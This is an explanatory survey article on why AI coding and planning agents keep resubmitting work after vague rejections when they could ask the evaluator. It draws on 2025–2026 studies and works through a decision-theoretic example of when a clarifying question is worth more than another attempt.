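# Why AI agents keep resubmitting after vague rejections instead of asking the evaluator

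## The submit and reject loop, and what an agent can do after a rejection

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a file editor or a program that runs code, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. People use agents to write software, prove theorems and draw up schedules. A judge has to accept most of this work before it counts as finished. The judge may be a colleague who reviews the code, a set of automatic tests, or a second model with a marking scheme. If the judge rejects a submission, the agent often gets another try.

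Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add a button that exports customer orders to a file. The agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), checks that the button works, and submits it. The reviewer replies, "Does not meet requirements." The agent rereads the task, suspects the date format is wrong, and changes it. When that patch is rejected with the same reply, the agent adds handling for empty orders, and the reviewer sends the same reply again. The reviewer wants semicolons between the columns because the company's accounting program can't read any other format, but neither the task nor the code mentions this. The agent might guess it on the next patch or only after dozens more, whereas a one-line question after the first rejection would have settled it.

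The reviewer in this story is the critic, or evaluator, which is the person, model or program that accepts or rejects the agent's work. "Does not meet requirements" is a vague rejection, meaning one that gives no usable reason. A retry is another attempt sent to the same critic. A query is a question the agent asks the critic, or someone else who has the missing fact, instead of making another attempt. A retry is wasted if evidence the agent already has rules it out, or if a question would have settled the matter with less trouble. Whether the second and third patches were wasted therefore depends partly on how much the reviewer minds being interrupted.

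The harness is the software between the model and the critic. It supplies the tools, records results and decides when the loop ends. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research and development tasks in computer science, defines an agent as a model paired with a harness, and treats the harness as part of what it measures. One reason to include the harness is that it determines what goes into the transcript, the running record of actions and results that the model reads before each step. In *AgentRewind* (2026), the harness wipes both the transcript and the files between attempts. The agent's only record of earlier attempts is a file of past failures, which contains the first unmet criterion, the feedback on it, and a count of consecutive submissions that failed at the same point.

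### What makes a rejection vague

Some loops give the agent detailed feedback. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an independent reviewer examines a proof without seeing the agent's reasoning, and the harness forwards the reviewer's full report with an instruction to revise and resubmit. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the amount of feedback depends on how many submissions the agent is allowed. A grading model checks the work against a list of requirements that the agent cannot see. An agent allowed only one submission gets no diagnosis, while an agent allowed two gets feedback drawn from the list if the first fails.

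Even a long rejection is, in practice, no more useful than a bare "no" if its advice would fit any answer. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) compared several ways of using further attempts after a failure, including solving the task again from scratch and revising the failed answer after a critic's message. The message had the same wording for every task and told the agent to verify its assumptions, check that the evidence was sufficient, and correct unsupported claims. Agents that received it did no better than agents that started again.

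Chatbot users also give vague rejections. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) adopts a classification of negative feedback that includes "Make Aware without Correction", for replies in which the user indicates only that the answer was wrong. Replies that also explain how to fix the answer have a separate category.

### The moves open to the agent

After a vague rejection, the agent can repeat the attempt, vary it, run tests of its own, ask the evaluator, ask someone else, or stop.

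Resubmitting the same work makes sense only if the verdict might change, for instance because an unreliable test failed by chance. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studies a related case, tool calls that time out. Repeating an identical call can be right in that case, provided that the tool guarantees against duplicates or the agent has proof that the first call never ran. A critic's rejection, however, means that the work was received and failed. Models still repeat themselves. In *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), models proposing edits from a fixed catalogue repeated old candidates at a rate of 0.30. The rate fell to 0.09 when the prompt stated that those candidates were already in use or had failed.

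Changing a submission helps if the change addresses the fault, which is hard even when the agent knows what the fault is. In *Seq@K* (2026), a study of repeated attempts under specific feedback, annotators judged that 22% of 842 revisions satisfied none of the outstanding requests, 34% satisfied some and 44% satisfied all. Even a revision that satisfied every request could fail by breaking a part that had passed before. After a vague rejection, the agent also has to guess where the fault is.

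The agent can run its own tests without involving the critic, using only its own computing time. These tests are good at catching violations of rules the agent already knows. They would have been useless in the export example because the agent would have written them to expect a comma.

An agent can ask its critic about a rejection only if the critic can answer. A test script returns a pass or a fail, perhaps with an error message, and cannot answer questions. A human reviewer can explain what was wrong. A model acting as the critic often could too, but the designers of the loop may not allow it. The grading model in *Continual Learning Exam*, for example, runs in an isolated environment, presumably because answering questions would give away the exam. Some harnesses give the agent no way to ask anyone. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), by contrast, the agent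 itself decides when to call a critic model, which returns a diagnosis and advice on what to look for next. This critic advises on work in progress and does not reject submissions. Most runs that called it did so once.

When the critic is a script, the person who wrote the task or the tests may still know the answer, and so may a colleague. In the example, anyone in the accounts department could answer, but these people have other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical model rather than an experiment, penalizes the agent for sending a question, for the human's answer and for the delay. If the agent has nothing left to do except find the missing fact, the best rule depends only on how many searches have failed. The agent keeps searching until that number reaches a threshold, then asks.

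Either the agent or the harness can end a run. *EvalBuilder* (2026) lets agents request an early finish, but its harness also ends a run after three consecutive rounds without enough improvement. *AgentRewind* similarly cuts off an agent after five submissions whose first failure is on the same criterion. A log that ends after the fifth rejection therefore doesn't prove that the agent gave up, or that it would never have asked the evaluator.

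### How often people reject without giving a reason

The best counts come from GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code. Outside contributors propose changes as pull requests, which the project's maintainers merge or close. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) sampled 109 rejected pull requests from each of five coding agents and 109 from human developers, 654 in all, and read the discussions to find out why each had failed. They could not tell for 67.9% of them, because nobody had left clear feedback. The share was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for humans, so the lack of feedback is mostly common to the site rather than specific to agents. Among agents, the share was above 80% for OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, but 49.5% for Devin and Claude Code. Weighting each agent by its number of rejected pull requests, instead of counting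 all five equally, would raise the agents' average from 69.0% to roughly 72%.

Three other teams reported lower figures: Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*; Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*; and Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*.

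| Study | Rejected pull requests examined | What counted as no reason | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654, of which 545 by agents | No explanatory comment or discussion | 67.9% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 by agents | No meaningful human interaction | 38% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 by agents, in popular projects, without those that only bots had reviewed | No reason visible in comments, test results or the circumstances of closing | 33.1% |
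| Alam and colleagues | 326 bug fixes by agents | Closed without explanation; never reviewed | 4.0%; 4.6% |

The spread comes largely from what each team accepted as a reason. Peralta and colleagues counted a failed automatic check as one. Alam and colleagues also traced linked issues, and attributed 72 of their 326 closures to another pull request that had already solved the problem. That kind of reason is in the project's records, but the maintainer may never have passed it on to the agent. The count by Nakashima and colleagues is closer to what an agent would read, but it runs high because it treats every pull request closed without merging as rejected, including those withdrawn by their own authors, in one case on the day of opening. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Hindi and colleagues in which most of the rejected pull requests had no inline review comments. Rejection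 without a reason seems common on GitHub, at somewhere between a third and two thirds of cases when measured by whether anyone explained the decision. None of these counts can show what an agent does next, since closing a pull request normally ends the exchange.

The closest evidence for a setting where the exchange continues after a rejection is a study of people acting as the evaluator. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and scheduling nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator knows the missing facts, for example that one vehicle must be back at the depot by 10:00, answers questions about specific objects, and accepts or rejects the agent's plans. To learn how people behave as operators, the team had 19 participants play the role on 22 of the tasks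 with a single planning agent, and collected 79 sessions with 321 replies. The participants were not experts in van routing, so the team gave them the hidden facts as notes and showed them a check of each plan against the true conditions.

After a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would have corrected it. People left this fact out even when it was on their screen. The team ran the same tasks with a simulated user, a language model with the notes and answering rules in its prompt, and the model left the fact out of only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. The human replies were also shorter, averaging 24 characters against the model's 35.

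Participants may have held back partly because of the study's rules. The team asked them to answer only questions about a specific object, so that the agent could not collect every note at once by asking "any other constraints?", and some may have been just as cautious in their rejections. But the simulated user had the same rule, so the rule alone cannot explain the gap. The gap matters for much of the research on agents that ask questions, because simulated users are cheap and many benchmarks depend on them. An ordinary simulated user's rejection usually contains the missing fact, so the agent can fix its work without asking. Tang and colleagues later built a simulator that imitates their participants, and it leaves the fact out 48% of the time.

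Chat users also seem to give little detail in their feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which most of the usable feedback came from short retries and terse follow-ups.

### The combination that nobody has tested

To test whether agents keep resubmitting when they should ask, an experiment would need a critic that rejects several attempts without giving a reason but answers questions, and an agent that can choose at each step to send a question or another attempt. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to combine these conditions.

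Ask2Decide is the closest match. Its operator rejects plans, often without giving the reason, but answers specific questions. The agent may revise its plan up to twice. Tang and colleagues focus on what agents find out before their first plan and on how good the final plan is. They do not report whether agents responded to a rejection by asking a question or by submitting a new plan, though one could presumably find this in their session logs.

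Records of everyday use have a similar gap. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. The contrast is suggestive, but pushback here includes corrections that spell out what to change, and the 3% covers all turns, not just those after a rejection. The developers had also volunteered to have their sessions logged, so they are early adopters and perhaps unusually demanding.

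Studies that cover only part of the loop are still useful because its steps can be examined separately: noticing that a fact is missing, asking instead of guessing, using the answer, and abandoning a failed approach. An agent that can't manage one of these steps in isolation will probably not manage it in combination with the others. Success on a single step is weaker evidence of how the agent will handle the whole loop. The agent also learns from a rejection that something is wrong, and one that asked nothing before its first attempt may well start asking after its second rejection, so rates of asking at the start of a task do not carry over to the middle of one.

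Models may also err by asking too many questions. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), models played a version of the board game Battleship in which they chose each turn between shooting at a hidden ship and asking a yes-or-no question of a partner who could see the whole board. The game involves no review of submitted work, and a missed shot is much more exact feedback than "does not meet requirements", but the choice between acting and asking is the same. The weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, used 14 to 15 of their 15 permitted questions per game, while GPT-5 and the human players used about eight. Players had little reason to save questions, which did not count against the limit on shots, but 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's could not have told the model anything new.

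## When a question is worth more than another attempt

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning a fact before acting. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate it in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the calculation to language-model agents. The agent begins with a list of things the user might want and a probability for each. It finds the action that does best on average under those probabilities. For each answer that a question might bring, it then updates the probabilities and picks the best action again. Averaging over the answers, with more weight on the likelier ones, gives the expected outcome after asking:

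value of a question = expected outcome after the answer − expected outcome of acting now

The agent should ask a question if the answer is worth more than the user's time and effort to give it. If no question is worth that much, the agent should act without asking.

The value of a question depends as much on the stakes as on the uncertainty. Dong and colleagues award 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. A question that raises the chance of being right by ten percentage points is therefore worth 0.1 points in the guessing game and 1 point in the diagnosis.

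Before subtracting any penalty for asking, the value of a question can't be negative, because the agent can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) states that, for this to hold, the question must change only what the agent knows and must leave the same actions available. A question that used up the agent's last turn would break the second condition.

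In Dong and colleagues' set-up, the agent acts once and the task ends. An agent that has been rejected can try again, so the main benefit of an answer is fewer later attempts. The agent should ask when it expects the answer to save more work on those attempts than the question takes.

### Sixteen possible requirements

Suppose a reviewer rejects a patch without giving a reason, and the agent narrows the cause to 16 equally likely requirements, exactly one of which is the real cause. Each submission tests one requirement and takes one unit of effort.

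An agent that never repeats a guess is equally likely to succeed on any submission from the first to the sixteenth, so it needs 8.5 submissions on average. An agent that guesses at random without remembering past guesses has a 1 in 16 chance each time, so it needs 16 on average. Keeping a record of failed guesses therefore saves an average of 7.5 submissions without asking the evaluator anything.

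If the reviewer answers yes/no questions truthfully, a good question splits the list in half. For example, the agent could ask "Is it about the file format?" when eight of the sixteen possibilities are.

| Questions asked | Requirements still possible | Expected submissions | Saved by the latest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8.5 | |
| 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
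| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

How many questions to ask depends on how heavily each one counts relative to a submission. If a question counts as 1.5 submissions, the agent should ask two and then guess among the four remaining possibilities, for an expected total of 5.5 (3 for the questions and 2.5 for the submissions). A third question would add 1.5 and save only 1. All four questions are worth asking if each counts as less than 0.5 submissions, and none is if each counts as more than 4.

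These figures measure the burden of a question relative to that of a submission, which may also take up somebody's time. If a person needs ten minutes to review a patch and one minute to answer a question, the figure is 0.1 and the agent should ask all four. If a script checks each patch in a second and only a busy engineer can answer questions, the agent should guess.

For an agent that never repeats a guess, a question loses value the longer the agent waits, because each rejection rules out one requirement. A question that halves the list of possible requirements saves 4 submissions at the start but only 3 after four rejections. If asking takes as much effort as 3.5 submissions, an agent that doesn't ask at once will soon have no reason to. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews several decision-theoretic treatments of clarification and notes that all of them predict some effect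 of timing. But for an agent that repeats guesses, the list never gets shorter, and a halving question saves 8 submissions however many have already failed. The agents most prone to repeating guesses therefore gain the most from asking.

The example favors guessing in one respect, because the right requirement is always on the list. Suppose there is a one in five chance that it isn't. After twelve rejections, that chance has risen to one half, and if the requirement is missing, every remaining guess will fail. An open question, such as "What should separate the columns?", can still help then. If the requirement is on the list, a reviewer who names it in reply saves all 7.5 submissions.

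### Questions that are worth little

Asking about a single candidate ("Is it the date format?") saves only 0.94 submissions in the example, because the answer is almost certainly no. In their Battleship study, Grand and colleagues measure a question by the uncertainty it removes. By that measure, a yes/no question is most informative when both answers are equally likely. A reliable answer then provides one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. If one answer in ten is wrong, the maximum falls to 0.531 bits.

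The saving in attempts falls by much less. With the same error rate, the first halving question in the example saves 3.2 submissions instead of 4, because the agent can try the eight more likely requirements first and then fall back on the others. The information an answer provides, measured in bits, differs from its value for the task, so an agent that maximizes information may ask about things that make no difference to what it does.

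Tang and colleagues measure how much each hidden fact matters in the planning tasks of Ask2Decide. They compare two versions of the problem, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't, and find the plan whose worse result across the two is least bad. The fact's value is the loss from that plan. It ranges from 0, when one plan is best either way, to 1, when any plan made without knowing the fact could turn out to be unusable or just as bad. This is a worst-case measure, whereas Dong and colleagues take an average.

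Some facts that sound important are not worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, the agent's records contain the wrong prices for glucose syrup and maltose. Correcting the syrup price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the same blend is best at both prices, so asking about it is pointless. Correcting the maltose price changes the best blend, so knowing that price has a value of 0.093.

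The value of learning a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In one routing task, learning that a vehicle must be back by 10:00 is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to an agent that knows all the other hidden facts. Learning that rides are limited to 25 minutes is worth nothing to the first agent and 0.141 to the second. An agent that ranks its questions only at the start may therefore ask the wrong ones later.

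### The theory of learning from language feedback

The sixteen-requirement example assumes a particular list and a particular kind of reply. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) treats the general case. In its setting, an agent acts repeatedly and receives text after each action, but never sees the action's reward.

In this theory, a hypothesis is a description of the problem complete enough to determine the reward of every action and the feedback on it. "The file must have semicolons between the columns" could be part of one. A verifier checks each hypothesis against an action and the feedback that followed, and returns 0 if they are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they aren't. It can rule out a hypothesis but can't prove one true. If the reviewer rejects a file with commas without saying why, the verifier can't rule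 out the hypothesis that the file needs semicolons or the hypothesis that only the dates are wrong. If the reviewer adds "wrong separator", the verifier can rule out the hypothesis that only the dates are wrong.

Xu and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension to measure how much the feedback reveals. It is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which, before each action, two hypotheses fit all the earlier feedback but predict different rewards for that action. If the dimension is small, an agent needs only a few attempts to learn how actions are rewarded.

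Their main example is a multi-step solution that earns a reward only if every step is right. The last column of the table below gives the rough size of the measure for four steps with ten options each.

| Feedback on an attempt | How the measure grows | Four steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | options to the power of steps | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | options × steps | 40 |
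| The correction of the first wrong step | steps | 4 |
| The full correct solution | constant | 1 |

Another of their examples uses a hidden string of binary digits. Four digits give 16 possible strings, so with pass-or-fail replies this is the same as the sixteen-requirement problem. If the reply marks each digit as right or wrong, the first submission reveals the whole string and the second is certain to succeed.

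The main theorem limits the total reward that an algorithm called HELiX loses compared with always taking the best action. HELiX keeps every hypothesis that still fits the feedback. If the same action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest predicted reward under any of them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss over T attempts grows no faster than the product of T^¾, the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, and a term that grows slowly with the number of distinguishable hypotheses. With the other terms fixed, sixteen times as many attempts raise the limit on the total loss eightfold, so the limit on the average loss per attempt halves.

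The proof needs three assumptions:

- The agent can work out from any hypothesis how much reward each action would earn, and the true hypothesis is among those it considers.
- It has a verifier, which in practice means it can interpret the feedback.
- The feedback is unbiased: on average, no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

A reviewer who consistently gives misleading reasons would violate the third assumption. Small errors in the verifier are tolerable, but they add a loss to every attempt, and making more attempts doesn't remove it. Xu and colleagues consider it an open question whether current language models can propose good enough hypotheses and score actions fairly under them.

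They also prove that, by their measure, detailed feedback is never harder to learn from than the reward alone, as long as the verifier can use the feedback to distinguish hypotheses that predict different rewards. The measure can still exaggerate the difficulty. If a critic names the right answer but doesn't reveal how other answers would score, the measure is infinite, even though the agent only needs to copy the answer.

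The theory covers rejections with more or less detail, but its agent can't ask for more detail. It receives feedback after every attempt, with no penalty. The theory still applies indirectly to questions. If a question gets the reviewer to point out the first wrong step, the agent moves from the first row of the table to the second, and it can weigh that gain against the drawbacks of asking.

### When retrying is the better choice

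Retrying makes sense when another attempt has few drawbacks, but computing time may be the smallest of these. A repeated tool call, as in the timeouts that Liu and colleagues studied, may carry out the same action twice. A wrong attempt can also be an easy way to get information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ambiguous questions and a simulated user who, in one version, corrected wrong answers. Their method compares the value of asking with the value of answering and perhaps being corrected. When corrections were available, the system using this method asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections combined. But those corrections addressed what the user had meant, and a vague rejection contains much less information, so an agent that expects one has less reason to try before asking.

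Retrying also makes sense when failures are random. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents recovered without any added help in all 102 runs with a temporary fault in their sandbox, the isolated environment where they run code. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, past failures are no reason to stop. But agents' attempts are seldom independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) points out that a failed attempt usually stays in the transcript and affects the next one, and proves in a mathematical model that clearing it reduces the number of attempts needed.

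Asking a critic a question is worthless if the critic can't explain its decisions. Agents shouldn't conclude that a critic can't explain itself from a vague rejection alone, since the operators in Ask2Decide often gave vague rejections but could still answer specific questions. An agent that expects an answer only half the time should halve the question's value. In the sixteen-requirement example, the first question would still be worth 2 submissions.

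The last case is an agent that can find the fault alone. In one example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, there is a 60% chance that the agent's records contain the missing fact, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search therefore succeeds with probability 0.30. After four failures, the next search has only a 0.04 chance of success, because the fact probably isn't there. The example assigns a penalty of 0.1 to each search, 1 to each period of delay, and 1 to an answer from a person, who is available half the time. If the penalty for interrupting the person is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. It should ask after one failed search if that penalty is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Asking sooner can be better when the agent has other work to do while it waits for the answer.

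All these rules depend on the agent's estimate of its own chances. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a rule for when to hand a task to a stronger model. Ignoring the computing that an early handover would save, the agent should hand over when its chance of success is below the stronger model's chance minus the ratio of the handover's cost to an error's cost. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and a handover costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 70%. Shaikh proves that the extra cost of using estimated chances depends on how accurate they are. An agent that is wrongly 95% sure of its work won't hand it over, and one that stays that sure of each new patch after a string of rejections won't ask.

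A fixed limit makes such estimates unnecessary. The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) asks a human after more than three consecutive failures on part of a task, a number chosen by experiment. Such a limit can suit agents that usually recover alone, but it ignores how much work a question would take or could save. In the sixteen-requirement example, if the reviewer will name the requirement when asked, and a question and an attempt each count as 1, asking immediately brings the total to 2. Waiting for four rejections raises it to about 5.1 on average.

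## What a bare rejection lets an agent fix

Researchers can estimate how much asking a question would help by letting an agent fail and then varying what they tell it. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* with OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as editing a slide or changing a system setting. A script checks the result of each task. In one version, an agent that failed was told only that it had failed and should try again. In another, a simulated user who knew what the script checked described the fault in two to four sentences, without step-by-step instructions. Both versions allowed up to five retries. In a third, the team rewrote the task description to state the script's requirements explicitly and gave the agent one attempt. The table gives average success rates over three runs of each task.

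| Model | One attempt | One attempt, clarified task | Retries after a bare message | Retries after targeted feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.681 | 0.645 | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.774 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.508 | 0.555 | 0.623 | 0.727 |

Retrying after a bare rejection produced 42% to 53% of the improvement that retrying after targeted feedback did, depending on the model. GPT-5 did better with one attempt at a clarified task than with up to six attempts at the original.

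Only some faults are easy to guess from a bare rejection. One task was to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the script checked the default for the whole program. "Default" has few other meanings here, so an agent might well try the right one next. Another task was to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude turned off the setting that controls dimming, but the script checked the setting for how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. Claude had followed the instruction, so rereading it would not have revealed the fault. After the simulated user named the setting and the value it should have, Claude passed on its next attempt.

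The gain from bare messages may come mostly from the extra attempts. The GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten separate attempts, so rerunning failed tasks without any message would also have raised its score.

### Bare feedback compared with fresh attempts

*Seq@K* compares two measures, which gives it the control that the OSWorld experiment lacks. Pass@K is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in K independent attempts, each prompted with only the task. Seq@K is the share it solves within K attempts when each new prompt also contains the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Both measures allow the same number of attempts, so the difference between them is what the history and feedback contribute.

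With five attempts and bare pass-or-fail feedback, that contribution varied widely. On DKR, a benchmark for domain knowledge reasoning, it averaged 1 point across six models. In DKR, the model acts as a specialized assistant, such as a podcast reviewer, and must satisfy every item in a marking scheme it can't see. On two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, bare feedback added 26 and 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each cell in the table gives the HumanEval Pro figure first and the MBPP Pro figure second.

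| Model | Independent attempts | Bare feedback | Failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8%, 63.7% | 61.7%, 80.7% | 97.5%, 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0%, 52.6% | 33.3%, 62.2% | 89.2%, 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2%, 59.3% | 37.5%, 58.5% | 57.5%, 77.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5%, 45.2% | 32.5%, 48.1% | 45.8%, 67.4% |

The difference between DKR and the exercises probably comes from where the missing information is. A programming exercise states what the code should do, so a model told that its code is wrong can compare the code with the statement and look for the bug. Sonnet did this well, but the two weakest models did not. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions on these exercises, while Sonnet never did.

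In DKR, a model may fail a requirement that it has no way to look up. In one task, the model acts as a strength coach for women, and a user who plays on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The marking scheme requires the model to refuse and to give the user's gender as the reason. If a model refused for another reason and was told only that it had failed, it might infer that it should have written the plan.

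The choice of coding tasks also favored bare feedback, because the team left out 15 of the original 100 exercises in which the tests call a function whose name appears nowhere in the task. In one of these, Sonnet saw the name `any_account_below_zero` in the details of a failed test, renamed its function and passed. With a bare rejection, it would have had to guess the name. These 15 exercises are the most similar to the export button example, where the need for semicolons was also unstated.

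For DKR, the team also measured what share of the requirements missed on a model's first attempt were met in its best later one. Five models together repaired 36.5% of them with independent attempts and 34.4% with bare feedback. With written critiques from a model that couldn't see the marking scheme, they repaired 36.8%, compared with 73.8% when the critic could see it. An agent that asks for help therefore needs to ask someone who knows the criteria, since anyone else's opinion may help no more than starting over.

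### Which part of a message helps

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, varied the contents of a rejection message piece by piece, using two small models and 50 small text-adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, a program ran it, and the model got at most four tries. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed.

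| Message after a failed plan | Games solved by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games solved by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error, with the number of the failed command | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command, in labelled fields | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and permitted commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same three items, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of permitted commands, and extra tries did not make up for its absence. Ray and Goyal raised the limit from four tries to eight on a subset of 15 games. With the original error, Qwen still solved four games and Llama two. With the list in labelled fields, Qwen went from 11 games solved to 12 and Llama from 9 to 11.

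The experiment doesn't show that knowing the location of a fault is useless, because both models could work out the location from any of the messages. The original error gave the number of the failed command, and the prompt for the next try included the rejected plan. In Xu and colleagues' theory, pointing out the first wrong step saves an enormous number of attempts compared with a bare verdict. The list of permitted commands also gave the models a lot of help. In the chest example, it included the command that won the game.

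The result suggests that an agent that can choose its question should ask what the evaluator would accept, not only which part is wrong. If the reviewer of the export button says only that the separator is wrong, the agent still has to choose among semicolons, tabs and other characters, but it can fix the file at once if the reviewer lists the separators that the accounting program can read.

### When a diagnosis adds nothing to another try

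In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) tested whether error messages help beyond the extra attempt that comes with them. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from the data of Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Each condition had 90 runs, three per question. With a description of the dataset and a single attempt, the model answered correctly in 46 runs. With up to three attempts and an error message after each failure, it answered correctly in 69. It also answered correctly in 69 runs in the control condition, where the harness resent the original request without indicating that anything had gone wrong.

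Agents corrected 14 of 20 failed runs after receiving error messages and 10 of 15 after a repeated request. With so few questions, the data can't rule out a difference of about 12 points in either direction. The increase from 46 correct answers with a single attempt to 69 with retries also overstates the effect of retrying. The error-message and repeated-request conditions already had 55 and 59 correct answers on the first attempt, compared with 46, although all three conditions began with the same prompt.

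A new attempt could avoid most of the faults in this experiment by luck. In 15 of the single-attempt runs, for example, the program imported a module that the safety checker forbids. The error messages covered crashes, forbidden code and badly formed output, but not whether the statistic was right. If a program ran and returned a wrong number, the harness accepted it, and 21 of the 90 runs with error messages ended this way.

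Unstated rules did far more damage. Necula first ran the experiment with instructions that left out two of the scoring program's requirements: the label for each entry in a ranking and the form of the unit. For example, the model labelled countries "geo", while the scorer required "code". With error messages, the model was right 53.3% of the time under these instructions and 76.7% under complete ones. When Necula rescored the original answers to accept any label, the figure rose to 74.4%, so most of the lost answers had the right content. The model was never told that the scorer had marked them wrong. Asking about the output format before the first attempt could have raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, on tasks where error messages had no measurable advantage over a fresh try.

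In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) ran a finer comparison with proofs in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked mathematical proofs. They took one failed proof for each problem and varied what they showed the model before it tried again. Every prompt in the table contained the theorem and an instruction to produce a correct, complete proof, and each model had four independent tries per prompt.

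| Added to the prompt | Solved by Qwen3.6-27B, of 167 | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and another problem's error message (two versions) | 26, 27 | 16, 12 |
| Notice and error message, without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |

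Even the bare notice of failure hurt Qwen's performance. Showing the failed proof hurt both models more, and they often copied it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar effect in small models, which were more likely to repeat a failed tool call when it was recorded. Adding the correct error message recovered most of Qwen's loss. An error message from another problem helped much less, so Qwen was using the content of the message. Most of the benefit came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used an outdated version of Lean. The error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25 on those problems, and from 10 to 15 on the other 117.

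Qwen still did no better with the error message than with a clean prompt. The same was true in longer runs of up to 64 attempts, on 11 problems per model. Qwen solved 44.5% with its failed proofs and their error messages in the transcript and 62.8% with fresh attempts, though the gap is uncertain with so few problems. DeepSeek-Prover solved 24.5% with the transcript and 75.3% with fresh attempts. The transcript also lengthened the input for each of Qwen's repair attempts to about 9,100 tokens (pieces of text), from 115.

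Both models are small, and Qwen ran with its thinking mode off, so a stronger model might make better use of the error messages. But the task also gives the agent little to ask about, because the theorem's statement specifies what the proof must establish and no reviewer has an extra requirement in mind. If a proof fails, the agent can reasonably clear its transcript and try again.

### Diagnosing a fault by experiment

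An agent with tools can investigate a bare rejection on its own. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents design 46 kinds of mechanism, from nail clippers to alarm clocks, and tested the designs in a physics simulator. Each agent had one run of up to three hours per mechanism. With full feedback, including measurements and the reasons for each failure, GPT-6 Astra produced 22 working mechanisms and Grok 4.6 produced 19. With only pass-or-fail results, Astra produced none and Grok produced eight.

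The agents that received only pass-or-fail results could still examine their designs, do their own calculations and order further tests. For a hinged toolbox, Astra ordered two tests that pushed the lid in opposite directions. Only the reverse push opened it, and Astra worked out that it had defined the hinge the wrong way round and corrected it. In effect, Astra used the simulator to answer a good yes/no question. Grok got a nail clipper to work after calculating how its linkage moved.

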